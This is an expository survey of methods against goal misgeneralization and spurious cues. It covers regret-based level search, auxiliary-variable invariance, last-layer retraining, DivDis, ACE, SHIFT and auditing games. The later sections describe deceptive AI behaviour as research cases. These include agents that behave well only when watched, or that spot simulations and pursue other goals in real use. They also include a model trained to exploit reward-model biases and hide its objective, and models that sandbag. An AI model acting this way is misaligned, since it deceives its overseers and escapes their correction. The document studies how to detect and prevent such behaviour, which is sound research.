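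When distinguishing levels made up 1% of the mix, every version of the search produced agents that went for the cheese in Cheese in the Corner. Domain randomization needed about 10% to do the same. The strongest version, which combined ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best achievable return, was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, even 1 in 100,000. If each of the 256 mazes the researchers simulated at once was new, a run of the cheese tasks at that share would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing levels from the mix, but ACCEL could make many variants of each one it found.

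Training with an adversary took about twice as long on the cheese tasks, 80 minutes instead of 40, but domain randomization did not become equally good when trained for longer. In Cheese on a Dish, when levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one were rarest, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did less to prevent the wrong goal than 200 million steps of most search methods.

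The search also reduced the effect of an inductive bias the researchers had built in. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input gave each position once, all the methods were fairly robust. Repeating the dish's position more times made domain randomization much more likely to produce a dish-seeking agent but had little effect on the search methods.

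### Failures that the search missed

The main versions of the search had nothing to amplify when the mix contained no distinguishing levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL move the cheese, or change the numbers of keys and chests, it prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal even when the original mix contained none. The designers did not have to know which proxy the agent had learned, but someone had to include the cheese's position among the things the program could change, because a program that could move only walls would never have found the problem.

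Regret is also hard to estimate, because the best achievable return is usually unknown. The exact method computed it by solving each maze, which for Keys and Chests meant comparing 21,600 possible orders for collecting the objects. The more practical method instead used the highest return the agent had ever earned on that level.

That substitute can miss the levels where a proxy does the most harm. Suppose a return of 1 is possible but the agent has ignored the cheese every time. Its highest return and its recent average are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0 when its true regret is 1. If the agent reaches the cheese once by chance, the estimate rises to nearly 1. A chance success is unlikely in the distinguishing levels of Keys and Chests, where chests are scarce. In that task, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it used the practical estimate, but did well when it used the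 exact calculation.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested individual agents on 122 versions of one maze, each with the cheese in a different place. Agents trained with better search methods generally succeeded with the cheese in more positions, but some still failed at certain positions. An agent can therefore score well on average in distinguishing levels and still fail in some of them.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing regret approximations fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as the simulated world grows. Their new measure, Maximised Negative Advantage, outperformed these approximations in their tests. Combined with a new way of generating levels, it consistently beat existing methods, especially in larger worlds. Their stated aim is better general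 performance, so these results do not directly show that the measure would expose a proxy goal.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability instead of estimated regret, favouring those that the agent solves some of the time but has not mastered. This makes sense for teaching skills, but it may miss a proxy goal. If an agent always walks past the cheese, it never solves the level, so the method treats the level as too hard to be worth practising, even if the agent could easily reach the cheese. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted that nobody had yet studied learnability as a way to prevent goal misgeneralization.

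### A search with a correct reward

The adversary resembles EIIL, which divides a fixed data set so that a reference model violates the invariance condition as much as possible. Both search for the worst case for the current model. But EIIL assumes that the model relies on an unwanted cue, and it discards the intended feature if the model has already learned it. The adversary doesn't need this assumption, because an agent that competently pursues the intended goal has little regret anywhere, so maximizing regret creates no pressure to train the agent out of that goal.

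The difference comes from the reward. Lin and colleagues proved that one cannot tell from pooled data whether colour or shape is the intended cue for the coloured digits. A designer who could print any digit in any colour and get its correct label would soon find out. The adversary can do the equivalent for an agent, because it can choose new levels and use the reward to tell which behaviour is right in them. This method therefore does not contradict the impossibility result, which applies to a designer without that information.

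The adversary also has to keep updating its list of difficult levels, whereas Just Train Twice worked worse when Liu and colleagues updated its list of mistakes. Just Train Twice depends on a model that stays flawed, but the adversary doesn't, because it searches for whatever regret remains. Once the agent goes for the cheese wherever it is, the search can move on to mazes where the agent gets lost.

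Regret also handles impossible cases better than a count of mistakes. A classifier appears to make a mistake on a randomly mislabelled picture, even though no sensible rule could have predicted the label. Regret compares the agent's performance with what was achievable, so an unsolvable maze does not count against the agent. This helps only if the estimate of what was achievable is accurate.

### What language-model agents would need

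The method needs a simulator that can produce distinguishing levels, a correct reward in those levels, and a usable estimate of regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare their assumption about the reward to how work such as Just Train Twice relies on correct labels.

They tested only mazes, so how far language-model agents meet these requirements is a matter of inference. It varies a great deal between tasks:

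| Task | Can a simulator produce distinguishing cases? | Is the reward correct in them? | Is the best result known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating algebraic expressions | Yes, easily | Yes, a program can check the answer and count needless questions | Yes |
| Repairing faulty programs | Often, by planting faults in working code | Only if the tests or reviewers are right | Yes, if a full repair is known |
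| Arranging someone's social life | Only for changes that someone thought to simulate | Only if the score reflects what the person would want | Usually not |

In the algebra task, Shah and colleagues gave a language model only examples with two unknowns. The model also handled one or three unknowns correctly, and asked needless questions only when there were none. Adding variety would therefore have exposed the fault only if it included expressions with no unknowns. A search over the number of unknowns would find that case quickly, even if the designer didn't suspect it, as long as the range started at zero.

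Repairing programs is closer to what such agents do in practice. If designers plant a fault in a working program, they know that a full repair exists, so an agent's regret is the gap between its score and the maximum. But an agent that passes the tests without repairing the fault also gets the maximum score, so its measured regret is 0 and the search misses the case.

A wrong test can do more damage. If it rejects a correct repair and accepts a false patch, the agent that made the repair has a measured regret of 1, while the agent that made the patch has none. Random sampling would include such cases only as often as they occur, but an adversary searching for high regret would select them more often, and training on them would push an honest agent towards the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare cases, and suggest that future methods treat the intended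 goal as uncertain in those cases.

For an assistant that arranges someone's social life, the simulator is the main obstacle. The search would have to invent a pandemic, or some other change that makes restaurants a bad place to meet, and simulate how a person's wishes would change. A language model could write many such scenarios, and another could play the person. The accuracy of the reward would then depend on whether the simulated person wants what a real person would. Hidden information also makes the task harder, because an assistant that doesn't know what someone wants may have some regret whatever it does, as with the two doors.

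Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or creating rare situations that produce high regret. However, a more capable agent may be better at recognizing a simulation. Theorem 2 applies only to levels in the adversary's search space. If real situations contain some sign that the simulated ones lack, an agent can have almost no regret on any simulated level and still pursue a different goal in the real world.

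## How much outside information is needed, and in what form?

The search for high regret uses a great deal of outside information, because the simulator supplies a correct reward on every level the adversary generates. Designers often have much less, perhaps only the time each example was recorded or a few hundred examples sorted by hand. Lin and colleagues proved that pooled data alone cannot identify the intended feature, so a method needs some outside information. A little can be enough if it concerns cases where the cue and the intended feature disagree.

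### A date or a place

The easiest information to get often comes with the data. A photograph may carry a time and a location, and a house sale has a date. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses such an auxiliary variable when nobody has recorded the environments. Like EIIL, it looks for the split of the data that makes the model violate the invariance condition most, but ZIN's split can depend only on the auxiliary variable. If the variable is the date, ZIN can separate early examples from late ones, but it cannot directly put all the high digits in one environment and all the low digits in the other.

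The auxiliary variable, z, has to meet two conditions. In the notation used here, y is the label, v is the intended features, s is any single spurious cue, and ρ(z) is a split based on z. H(y | …) is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the listed quantities are known.

1. H(y | v, ρ(z)) = H(y | v) for every split ρ.
2. For every cue s, some split ρ makes H(y | s, ρ(z)) smaller than H(y | s) by at least a fixed positive amount.

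The first condition means that the variable adds no information about the label once we know the intended features. The second means that the variable can expose every spurious cue, because for each cue, some split changes the cue's relation to the label.

In the coloured digits example, shape is the intended feature and the variable is a record of the environment. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, so it leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the label whether or not we know the environment. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so it leaves 0.610 bits in the pooled data but an average of 0.595 bits if we know the environment. We can identify colour as the spurious cue from this small drop.

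Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, ZIN finds the intended features if both conditions hold. If the first condition fails, ZIN excludes an intended feature, and if the second fails, it includes a spurious cue. The proofs cover models that select from a list of features or combine them linearly, but not networks that learn their own features from pixels.

In the experiment where the cue's strength changed over time, Lin and colleagues gave ZIN the time. ZIN's accuracy in the worst test condition was between 75.9% and 85.4% across the three tests, within 0.6 points of invariant learning with known environments. EIIL reached 53.8% at best. On house prices, ZIN was given the year of construction and had an average squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ordinary training. EIIL's error stayed near 0.97 even when it was also given the year.

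Lin and colleagues advise against using an auxiliary variable that directly causes the label or results from it. In the land-cover task, ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy on African data with location as the variable, but 62.5% with climate, which helps to predict land cover and so breaks the first condition. EIIL reached 64.8% with no auxiliary variable.

More variables can also help. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognize smiles in celebrity photographs where smiling was correlated with gender, and withheld the gender labels. With one other annotation, ZIN's worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ordinary training. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. Invariant learning that used the gender labels reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations was high cheekbones, which is a doubtful choice because smiling raises the cheeks. ZIN improved anyway, so a good score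 does not show that the variables meet the conditions.

Chen and colleagues object that designers cannot verify these conditions without more assumptions, and that suitable variables are often unavailable or expensive for data such as molecules. They are right about testing, since the first condition refers to the intended features, which the designer is trying to find. But a designer can sometimes argue for the conditions from knowledge of how the data arose. It is easier to judge whether a camera's clock could affect which animal is in the picture than to list every cue a network might use.

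The second condition is harder to defend because it covers cues nobody has thought of. It also fails whenever a cue fits the training data perfectly, as "go right" does in CoinRun.

### A few hundred sorted examples

If designers know the cue, they can sort some examples into groups and use them to correct a trained network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer, which combines the features computed by the earlier layers into an answer. They fit the new layer on a small set of examples in which every group is equally common, and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

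On Waterbirds, about 500 images were enough. The network had 2,048 features, so Kirichenko and colleagues added a penalty that made the new layer ignore most of them. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training, which needs a group label for every training example, in the last column:

| Data set | Ordinary training | New last layer | Worst-group training |
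|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. MultiNLI has 82,462 validation examples, but only 613 belong to the smallest of its six groups, so a balanced set can contain at most 3,678.

This works because ordinary training had already taught the network about birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested the ordinary Waterbirds network on birds against a plain grey background, its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. They also trained a network on data with every exception removed, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. Its worst-group accuracy was 31.9%, and training a new last layer raised it to 89.9%. The smallest group in the Waterbirds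 training set has 56 images, so each balanced set for this test had at most 224 images.

The second result shows that a network can learn the intended feature even when training never requires it. This matters for goal misgeneralization, where the proxy often fits the training data perfectly. But much of the result may be due to pretraining on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. Without pretraining, a new last layer reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, even with the exceptions left in the training data.

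Kirichenko and colleagues also found a case where the network had mostly failed to learn the intended feature. They used images with a handwritten digit (the spurious cue) above a car or truck (the intended feature). When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the network's features were about as useful for recognizing vehicles as those of a network trained only on the digits, which gave 61.4% accuracy. Changing the last layer can't help much in such a case, because that layer can only use what the earlier layers compute.

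In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data and found that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

If the cue is unknown, nobody knows how to balance the set. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a later version that instead gives extra weight to held-out examples with a high loss, but it again relies on the assumptions behind learning from mistakes.

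### Unlabelled examples and a choice

Designers may be able to collect examples from new conditions without knowing which cue will fail there. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses such examples without labels. Its method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more heads, separate final layers that each give their own answer. All the heads must fit the labelled training data, but the method pushes them to answer independently of each other on the unlabelled data. Someone then picks which head to use.

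Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand. One head can learn the animal and another the background, and both will be right on every training picture. They disagree on a new picture of a cow on sand, and the label of that picture shows which head to keep.

To separate the heads, DivDis adds a penalty based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one head's answer helps predict the other's. If the unlabelled pictures contain each combination of animal and background equally often, the animal head and the background head agree half the time. Knowing one answer then doesn't help predict the other, so their mutual information is 0. Two heads that both follow the background have a mutual information of 1 bit. The value is also 1 bit if one head follows the background and the other always gives the opposite answer, even though they disagree on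 every picture. Lee and colleagues therefore penalize mutual information instead of simply rewarding disagreement.

The penalty suits this example because the new pictures completely break the link between animal and background. If 80% of them still followed the old pattern, the two correct heads would agree 80% of the time and have a mutual information of about 0.28 bits, so the penalty would push them away from the rules we want them to learn. If all the new pictures followed the old pattern, nothing in them could separate the heads.

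Lee and colleagues describe several ways to choose a head. A person can label the examples on which the heads disagree most, or label a random sample, which takes more labels. They can also use Grad-CAM images, which highlight the regions that influenced each head, to choose the head influenced by the right regions. This needs no labels from the new conditions, but a person must inspect the model.

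DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% on a version of Waterbirds where the spurious cue always matched the label in the labelled data. Two independently trained networks reached 36.0%, even when Lee and colleagues picked the better one in the same way, because both had learned much the same rule. In these fully correlated tasks, DivDis with 4 labels from the new conditions outperformed last-layer retraining with 128. On a large collection of tumour images, DivDis had 90.4% accuracy at a hospital absent from the labelled data, compared with 86.7% for the best competing method.

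It was less successful on the standard CelebA task, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. Just Train Twice did much better there when its settings were chosen using group labels, but worse when they were chosen without those labels.

### One bit in CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to an agent. Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) first trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly to the right and receiving no reward, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. It compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

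With ACE, a person can look at one typical high-reward image for each of the two candidates and choose which candidate is correct. This choice provides one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen candidate to calculate its own reward. Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" agent, which did not receive this information and maximized the average of the two candidates.

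| Agent | Test levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always goes right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The agent given the human choice also behaved as if its goal were the coin. In a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

This is the most direct evidence that a small amount of human input can correct a proxy goal that nobody had told the algorithm about, but it comes from one game. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot examine how it produces the two candidates, which is its most important step. The final agent also still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained with the true reward on such levels, so it is unclear how many of those misses came from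 pursuing the wrong goal and how many from lack of skill.

Besides the single bit, the 50 new levels were also outside information. They contained the cases that distinguished the two candidates, and the experimenters provided them because they knew the coin's position was the problem. A designer who didn't know this might have collected 50 levels with new monsters and the coin still at the end. Both candidates would then have fitted everything the agent saw, and ACE would have had no basis for separating them.

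### Asking an expert

An agent that can act does not have to wait for distinguishing cases to turn up. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) studies agents that learn by copying an expert. Suppose a light on a car's dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A system copying the driver may learn to brake when the light is on, instead of when someone steps into the road. Its input includes everything the driver sees, but doesn't indicate which of those things cause the driver to act.

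The method first trains policies for many hypotheses about which inputs matter to the expert. It then runs these policies and asks the expert what to do in situations where they disagree. De Haan and colleagues report that this takes far fewer questions than DAgger, an earlier method in which the expert gives the right action for situations the learner reaches. It needs fewer because the questions only have to separate a fairly small set of candidates. When no expert is available, the learner can run the policies and compare their rewards.

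*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) proposes a method that hides confusing inputs from the learner without needing an expert to question or the expert's reward. Designers must be able to choose the state in which each run starts. The algorithm is provably conservative, and varying the starting state reduces its excess conservatism. In tests on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and moving a robot arm, the learner performed nearly as well as one whose confusing inputs the researchers had removed by hand.

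Collecting more answers from people does not make up for asking the wrong questions. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study that learned reward functions from human comparisons, in which people say which of two courses of action they prefer. In all three robot tasks, the learned reward still depended on the wrong things even with many comparisons. A comparison cannot help distinguish the intended goal from the proxy if both favour the same option.

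A deployed agent also has to recognize when to ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking consistently improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask asked only after they had made mistakes.

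Their explanation is that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin at all. A level with the coin in the wrong place may therefore not look unusual to the agent. The Waterbirds network, by contrast, had learned bird features even when the background predicted every label. A new last layer would probably not help the CoinRun agent much, because there may be no coin feature for it to use. ACE avoided this problem by learning candidate rewards directly from the images.

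### How many answers?

In the ideal case, each yes-or-no answer from a human rules out half of the remaining candidate rules, so the designer needs about log₂ n answers to identify the intended rule among n candidates. For example, if 20 features matched the label perfectly throughout training and the intended rule uses some subset of them, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible subsets, and 20 answers identify the right one.

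The number depends heavily on which rules the designer is willing to consider. Let each feature and the label have two possible values:

| Rules under consideration | Candidates | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one of the 20 features | 20 | 5 |
| One rule for each subset of the features | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Any rule that fits the training data | 2^1,048,574 | 1,048,574 |

The number in the last row is so large because the training data show only two of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of features, the one where every feature points to one label and the one where every feature points to the other. A rule could give any answer for each of the rest, so someone would have to label them all. The numbers in the other rows are low because of assumptions about which kinds of rules are plausible. DivDis makes these assumptions through its network and number of heads, and ACE makes them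 by producing only two candidates.

The candidates also have to include the intended goal or feature. If ACE had produced "go right" and "go to the highest platform", a person could have answered honestly and still chosen the wrong goal. A "neither" option would reveal the problem but wouldn't supply the intended goal. With DivDis, a designer could notice that even the best head gets many of the newly labelled examples wrong. But a head that relies on a cue that also agrees with the intended feature in the new data will pass this check.

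Each wrong answer matters more when there are so few answers. If each of the 20 answers has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, they will all be right only 36% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 86% but requires 60 answers. Asking five times raises it to 98% and requires 100 answers, which is still far fewer than the number of examples in most training sets.

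Collecting more answers does not help when the same thing, such as a confident tone, fools people every time. The procedure will then select the proxy with apparent certainty. Therefore, 20 answers from someone who can check the facts may be more useful than 20 million from people who can't.

Some questions are also hard to pose. To rule out "answer honestly except when nobody can check", a designer needs a case where the model believes nobody can check, and a capable model may realize that the designer can.

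### Acting before anyone has answered

An agent may have to act while several candidates are still possible. Armstrong and colleagues' prudent agent, which had two candidates, pursued both. It scored 6.3 points above the standard agent and 6.3 points below the agent that knew which candidate was right, so it gained half the benefit of having a human choose.

CoinRun is favourable to this approach because an agent can often both collect the coin and reach the end of the level, but other goals conflict. Suppose one action scores 1 on the intended goal and 0 on the proxy, a second scores 0 and 1, and a compromise scores 0.6 on both. Averaging favours the compromise, 0.6 to 0.5, so the agent gives up 40% of the intended goal in case the proxy is the real goal. If the best compromise scores only 0.4 on both, the first two actions tie at 0.5, and averaging gives the agent no reason to prefer the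 right one.

Averaging also depends on the scale of each reward, which is arbitrary. If the proxy has the larger scale, the "cautious" agent will mostly pursue the proxy. Someone has to decide how to make the candidate rewards comparable, because the training data do not determine this.

A stricter agent could act only when every candidate recommends the same thing. Suppose there are 20 candidates, each following one feature, and each feature independently points the wrong way in 1% of new situations. All 20 agree about 82% of the time, so the agent would stop or ask for help in the other 18% of situations. If conditions change so much that each feature is no better than a coin toss, all 20 agree in about one situation in 524,000. The agent would then be safe if the right candidate is among the 20 and doing nothing is safe, but almost useless.

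The agent quickly becomes less cautious if someone answers its questions. In those badly changed conditions, each answer would rule out about half of the wrong candidates, and after seven answers there is an 86% chance that only the right candidate is left. If nobody answers, the agent stays as cautious as it was at the start. Stopping can also cause harm. A delivery robot can wait for instructions, but a car on a motorway may have only a second or two to respond.

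## Can people find the unwanted cue by looking inside the model?

Asking a person which rule is right works only if someone can find a case where the candidate rules give different answers, and sometimes nobody can. Suppose a designer trains a classifier to detect pneumonia, but every X-ray with pneumonia comes from one hospital and every X-ray without it comes from another. One classifier might learn the signs of the disease, and another might learn to tell the hospitals' images apart. Both give the right answer for every X-ray the designer has, and getting an X-ray on which they disagree might mean moving sick patients between hospitals.

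Two classifiers C₁ and C₂ are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs if

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every input x in the set.

The designer has to decide which classifier will be more accurate on the wider range of inputs expected in use, without any labelled examples on which the classifiers disagree. In a milder version of the problem, the designer has unlabelled inputs of that kind, which DivDis requires. In the strict version, the designer has none, so the only evidence is how each classifier arrives at its answers.

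The same problem arises with an agent that behaves well only because it might be watched. The agent has to work out whether someone is watching, and its actions depend on the answer. A person who could see that computation would have a reason to distrust the agent before it did anything wrong.

### Breaking a model's activity into features

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. The individual numbers, or neurons, rarely have a clear meaning, because each one responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites these lists in terms of features that people can more easily understand:

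activation = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + constant + error

Each v is a fixed pattern of activations that represents one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training keeps the error small and penalizes the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at once. The features don't have names, so people work out what each one represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

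Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. They asked people to rate how interpretable the autoencoders' features and the model's neurons were, from 0 to 100. In a classifier built on this model, the most important features scored 81.5 on average and the most important neurons scored 36.0. The raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, so a more typical group might have found the features harder to interpret.

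### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these features in a method called SHIFT, which they tested on the task of telling professors from nurses in short professional biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

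After ordinary training, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender in 87.4% of the test biographies and their profession in only 61.9%. These figures imply that it was right about 99% of the time when gender and profession pointed to the same answer, and followed gender about 75% of the time when they didn't.

SHIFT has four steps:

1. Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
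2. Have a person examine each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features by setting their strength to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same training data.

The first step measures the effect of a feature on an input x as

effect = m(x with the feature set to 0) − m(x)

where m is the classifier's loss on the correct label. A large positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the feature. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues used an approximation that estimates many effects at once.

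They found 67 features with effects above their chosen threshold and judged 55 irrelevant to the task because these seemed to concern gender. One of the 55 responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept others, such as one that responded to "nurse" and "RN".

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
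|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match it about half the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all the dependence on gender. The retraining changed only the final layer and used the same male professors and female nurses as before. It didn't need the balanced examples that Kirichenko and colleagues used to correct a final layer, because the gender features were already gone and the new layer had to use the remaining features.

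Marks and colleagues also used the labels in the balanced data to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing those gave the same accuracy on profession, 88.5%, but a lower worst-group accuracy of 62.9%. Choosing features by human judgement therefore worked at least as well as using the labels this way. Removing 55 neurons picked using the labels gave an accuracy on profession of only 75.5%. They couldn't try SHIFT itself on neurons because they found almost none that a person could interpret.

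A person can also list what the classifier should use, instead of rejecting what it shouldn't. Marks and colleagues compared their method with one in which the classifier could use only the similarity between a biography and 20 keywords, including "hospital" and "tenure". This classifier had 83.3% accuracy on profession and 67.7% on the worst group.

### What the person contributes

SHIFT requires 67 yes-or-no judgements about which concepts are relevant, but no labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. The judgements supply the information that Lin and colleagues proved is missing from pooled data. Designers who wanted a gender classifier could have started from the same biographies and the same 67 features and removed the profession features instead.

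This lets SHIFT avoid the main weakness of methods like EIIL, which discard whatever the reference model relied on. A person examining a traffic-light classifier would keep colour, however easily the network had learned it. The person also doesn't have to think of the unwanted cue in advance, only recognize it when they see it.

The experiment only partly tests that last advantage, because the people who judged the features had built the data set and knew that gender was the cue. Professors and nurses are also an easy case, but even here two sensible judges could disagree about a feature for caring language. It might be fair evidence that someone is a nurse, or it might mostly reflect how people write about women.

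A judge can also only reject features that the sparse autoencoder finds. In Pythia-70M, the error term accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and a cue in that term would have no feature to switch off. SHIFT doesn't create missing features. If the CoinRun agent has no internal representation of the coin, as Trinh and colleagues suspected, removing "go right" would leave it without a useful goal.

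### Did the data separate the cues after all?

Marks and colleagues worked out what each feature meant by looking at passages from The Pile, a large general collection of text that presumably includes male nurses and female professors. One could therefore object that SHIFT did use inputs that break the correlation between gender and profession, which would place it between the strict and milder versions of the problem. Marks and colleagues acknowledge using this extra text, but point out that it had no labels and that none of it came from the biography data set.

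Defenders of the method reply that the training biographies alone would have been enough. People can recognize a feature that responds only to "she" and "her" as a feature for female pronouns, even if every woman in the data is a nurse. The data couldn't rule out that the feature represents "female pronouns that refer to nurses", but that would be a strange thing for a model to learn.

The reply is convincing for pronouns, because people already know what they mean, but it is weaker for cues that people can't recognize by sight. If a feature of the pneumonia classifier responded to a faint grey texture, a radiologist who had only the original X-rays might not be able to tell whether the texture came from the patient's lungs or the hospital's scanner. The radiologist would need an image that separates the two, which the designer didn't have.

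### "True" and "what smart people believe"

A harder case comes from research on eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to find out what a model internally represents as true when its answers can't be trusted. One classifier could label statements by whether they are true, and another by whether smart people would think they are true. The two would agree on every statement that people can reliably check. They would differ only where smart people are wrong, and there nobody can supply the correct label.

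Looking inside the model may not help. One classifier might have a feature for "true" and the other a feature for "true according to smart people", but both features would respond to the same statements among those a person can check, so they would be as hard to tell apart as the classifiers themselves. Even people who favour this approach expect SHIFT to fail here in its present form, because it identifies features by the text that activates them and the words they promote. They hope to learn more from how features interact. For example, it would be a warning sign if a supposed truth feature depended on how smart the questioner was.

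Some unwanted rules should be easier to spot because they involve a concept that the intended rule doesn't need. Suppose a system is supposed to report whether a diamond is still in a vault, but instead reports whether the cameras show one. Its answers always depend on the cameras, so a feature for cameras would be suspicious even if nobody knew where the diamond was.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested a simpler version of the truth problem. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They made 96 such models, using 12 data sets.

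They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. In the most demanding test, they trained a probe on Alice's easy questions and tested whether it could find the correct answers to Bob's hard ones. The probe could learn to track either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same in Alice's questions and differ only in Bob's.

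Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe that had learned Bob's errors scored 0.53 on average, while one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method for the demanding test closed 75% of this gap, or a score of about 0.79. When training wasn't restricted to easy questions, it closed 89%.

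The probes therefore mostly tracked the truth, although their training data fitted another rule equally well. This depended on probing the middle layers, since probes on later layers generalized less predictably. Probes trained on all the examples, including Bob's, but without labels, did much worse. One method closed 15% of the gap and another closed 36%. Both still required correct labels to establish which end of the probe's scale meant "true".

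These results make it more plausible that a model can represent the truth separately from what it outputs. But Bob's errors followed simple rules that had just been added by the researchers, who knew the right answers. The experiment included no equivalent of a mistaken belief shared by every smart person.

### Blocking a concept during training

SHIFT removes features from a classifier that has already learned to use them. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed blocking the unwanted concepts while the model is still learning, a method they call concept ablation fine-tuning. A person first identifies patterns of activation that represent those concepts. During fine-tuning, the method subtracts the part of each activation that follows such a pattern:

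h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the activation and v is the pattern, scaled to length 1. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so the first component no longer carries any information. The training data stay the same, but the model has to fit them without the blocked concept.

Casademunt and colleagues tried this method on multiple-choice questions that contained a spurious cue. They also tried it on emergent misalignment, a problem closer to goal misgeneralization, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The model trained with this method still learned to write insecure code, but it was up to 10 times less misaligned than a model fine-tuned in the usual way. As in SHIFT, someone still had to decide which concepts to block.

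*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes a similar method for a language model that reads medical records. Blocking concepts related to artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of concepts related to mortality made them worse. The improvement therefore came from choosing the right concepts to block, not simply from removing information.

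### Auditing for a hidden objective

In all these experiments, people either knew the unwanted concept or had a short list to judge. Auditing games test whether people can find a model's objective without knowing what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 biases and trained a language model to exploit them as if they were real biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The biases included preferences for recipes with chocolate and for an unusual style of naming variables in Python code. They also trained the model not to reveal its objective.

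Four teams then investigated the model without being told what the objective was, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried prompts designed to expose the objective, so the result doesn't show that looking inside the model was necessary. Four teams are also too few to show how much of the difference in results was due to access.

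Auditors sometimes do much worse. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes another game with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

To speed up such audits, Kocher and colleagues run the fine-tuned model and the original model on ordinary web text and compare the scores each gives to every possible next word. They then list the words whose scores fine-tuning raised most often. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. In models with planted biases like those in the 2025 game, the list pointed to more than a third of the biases without any targeted questions.

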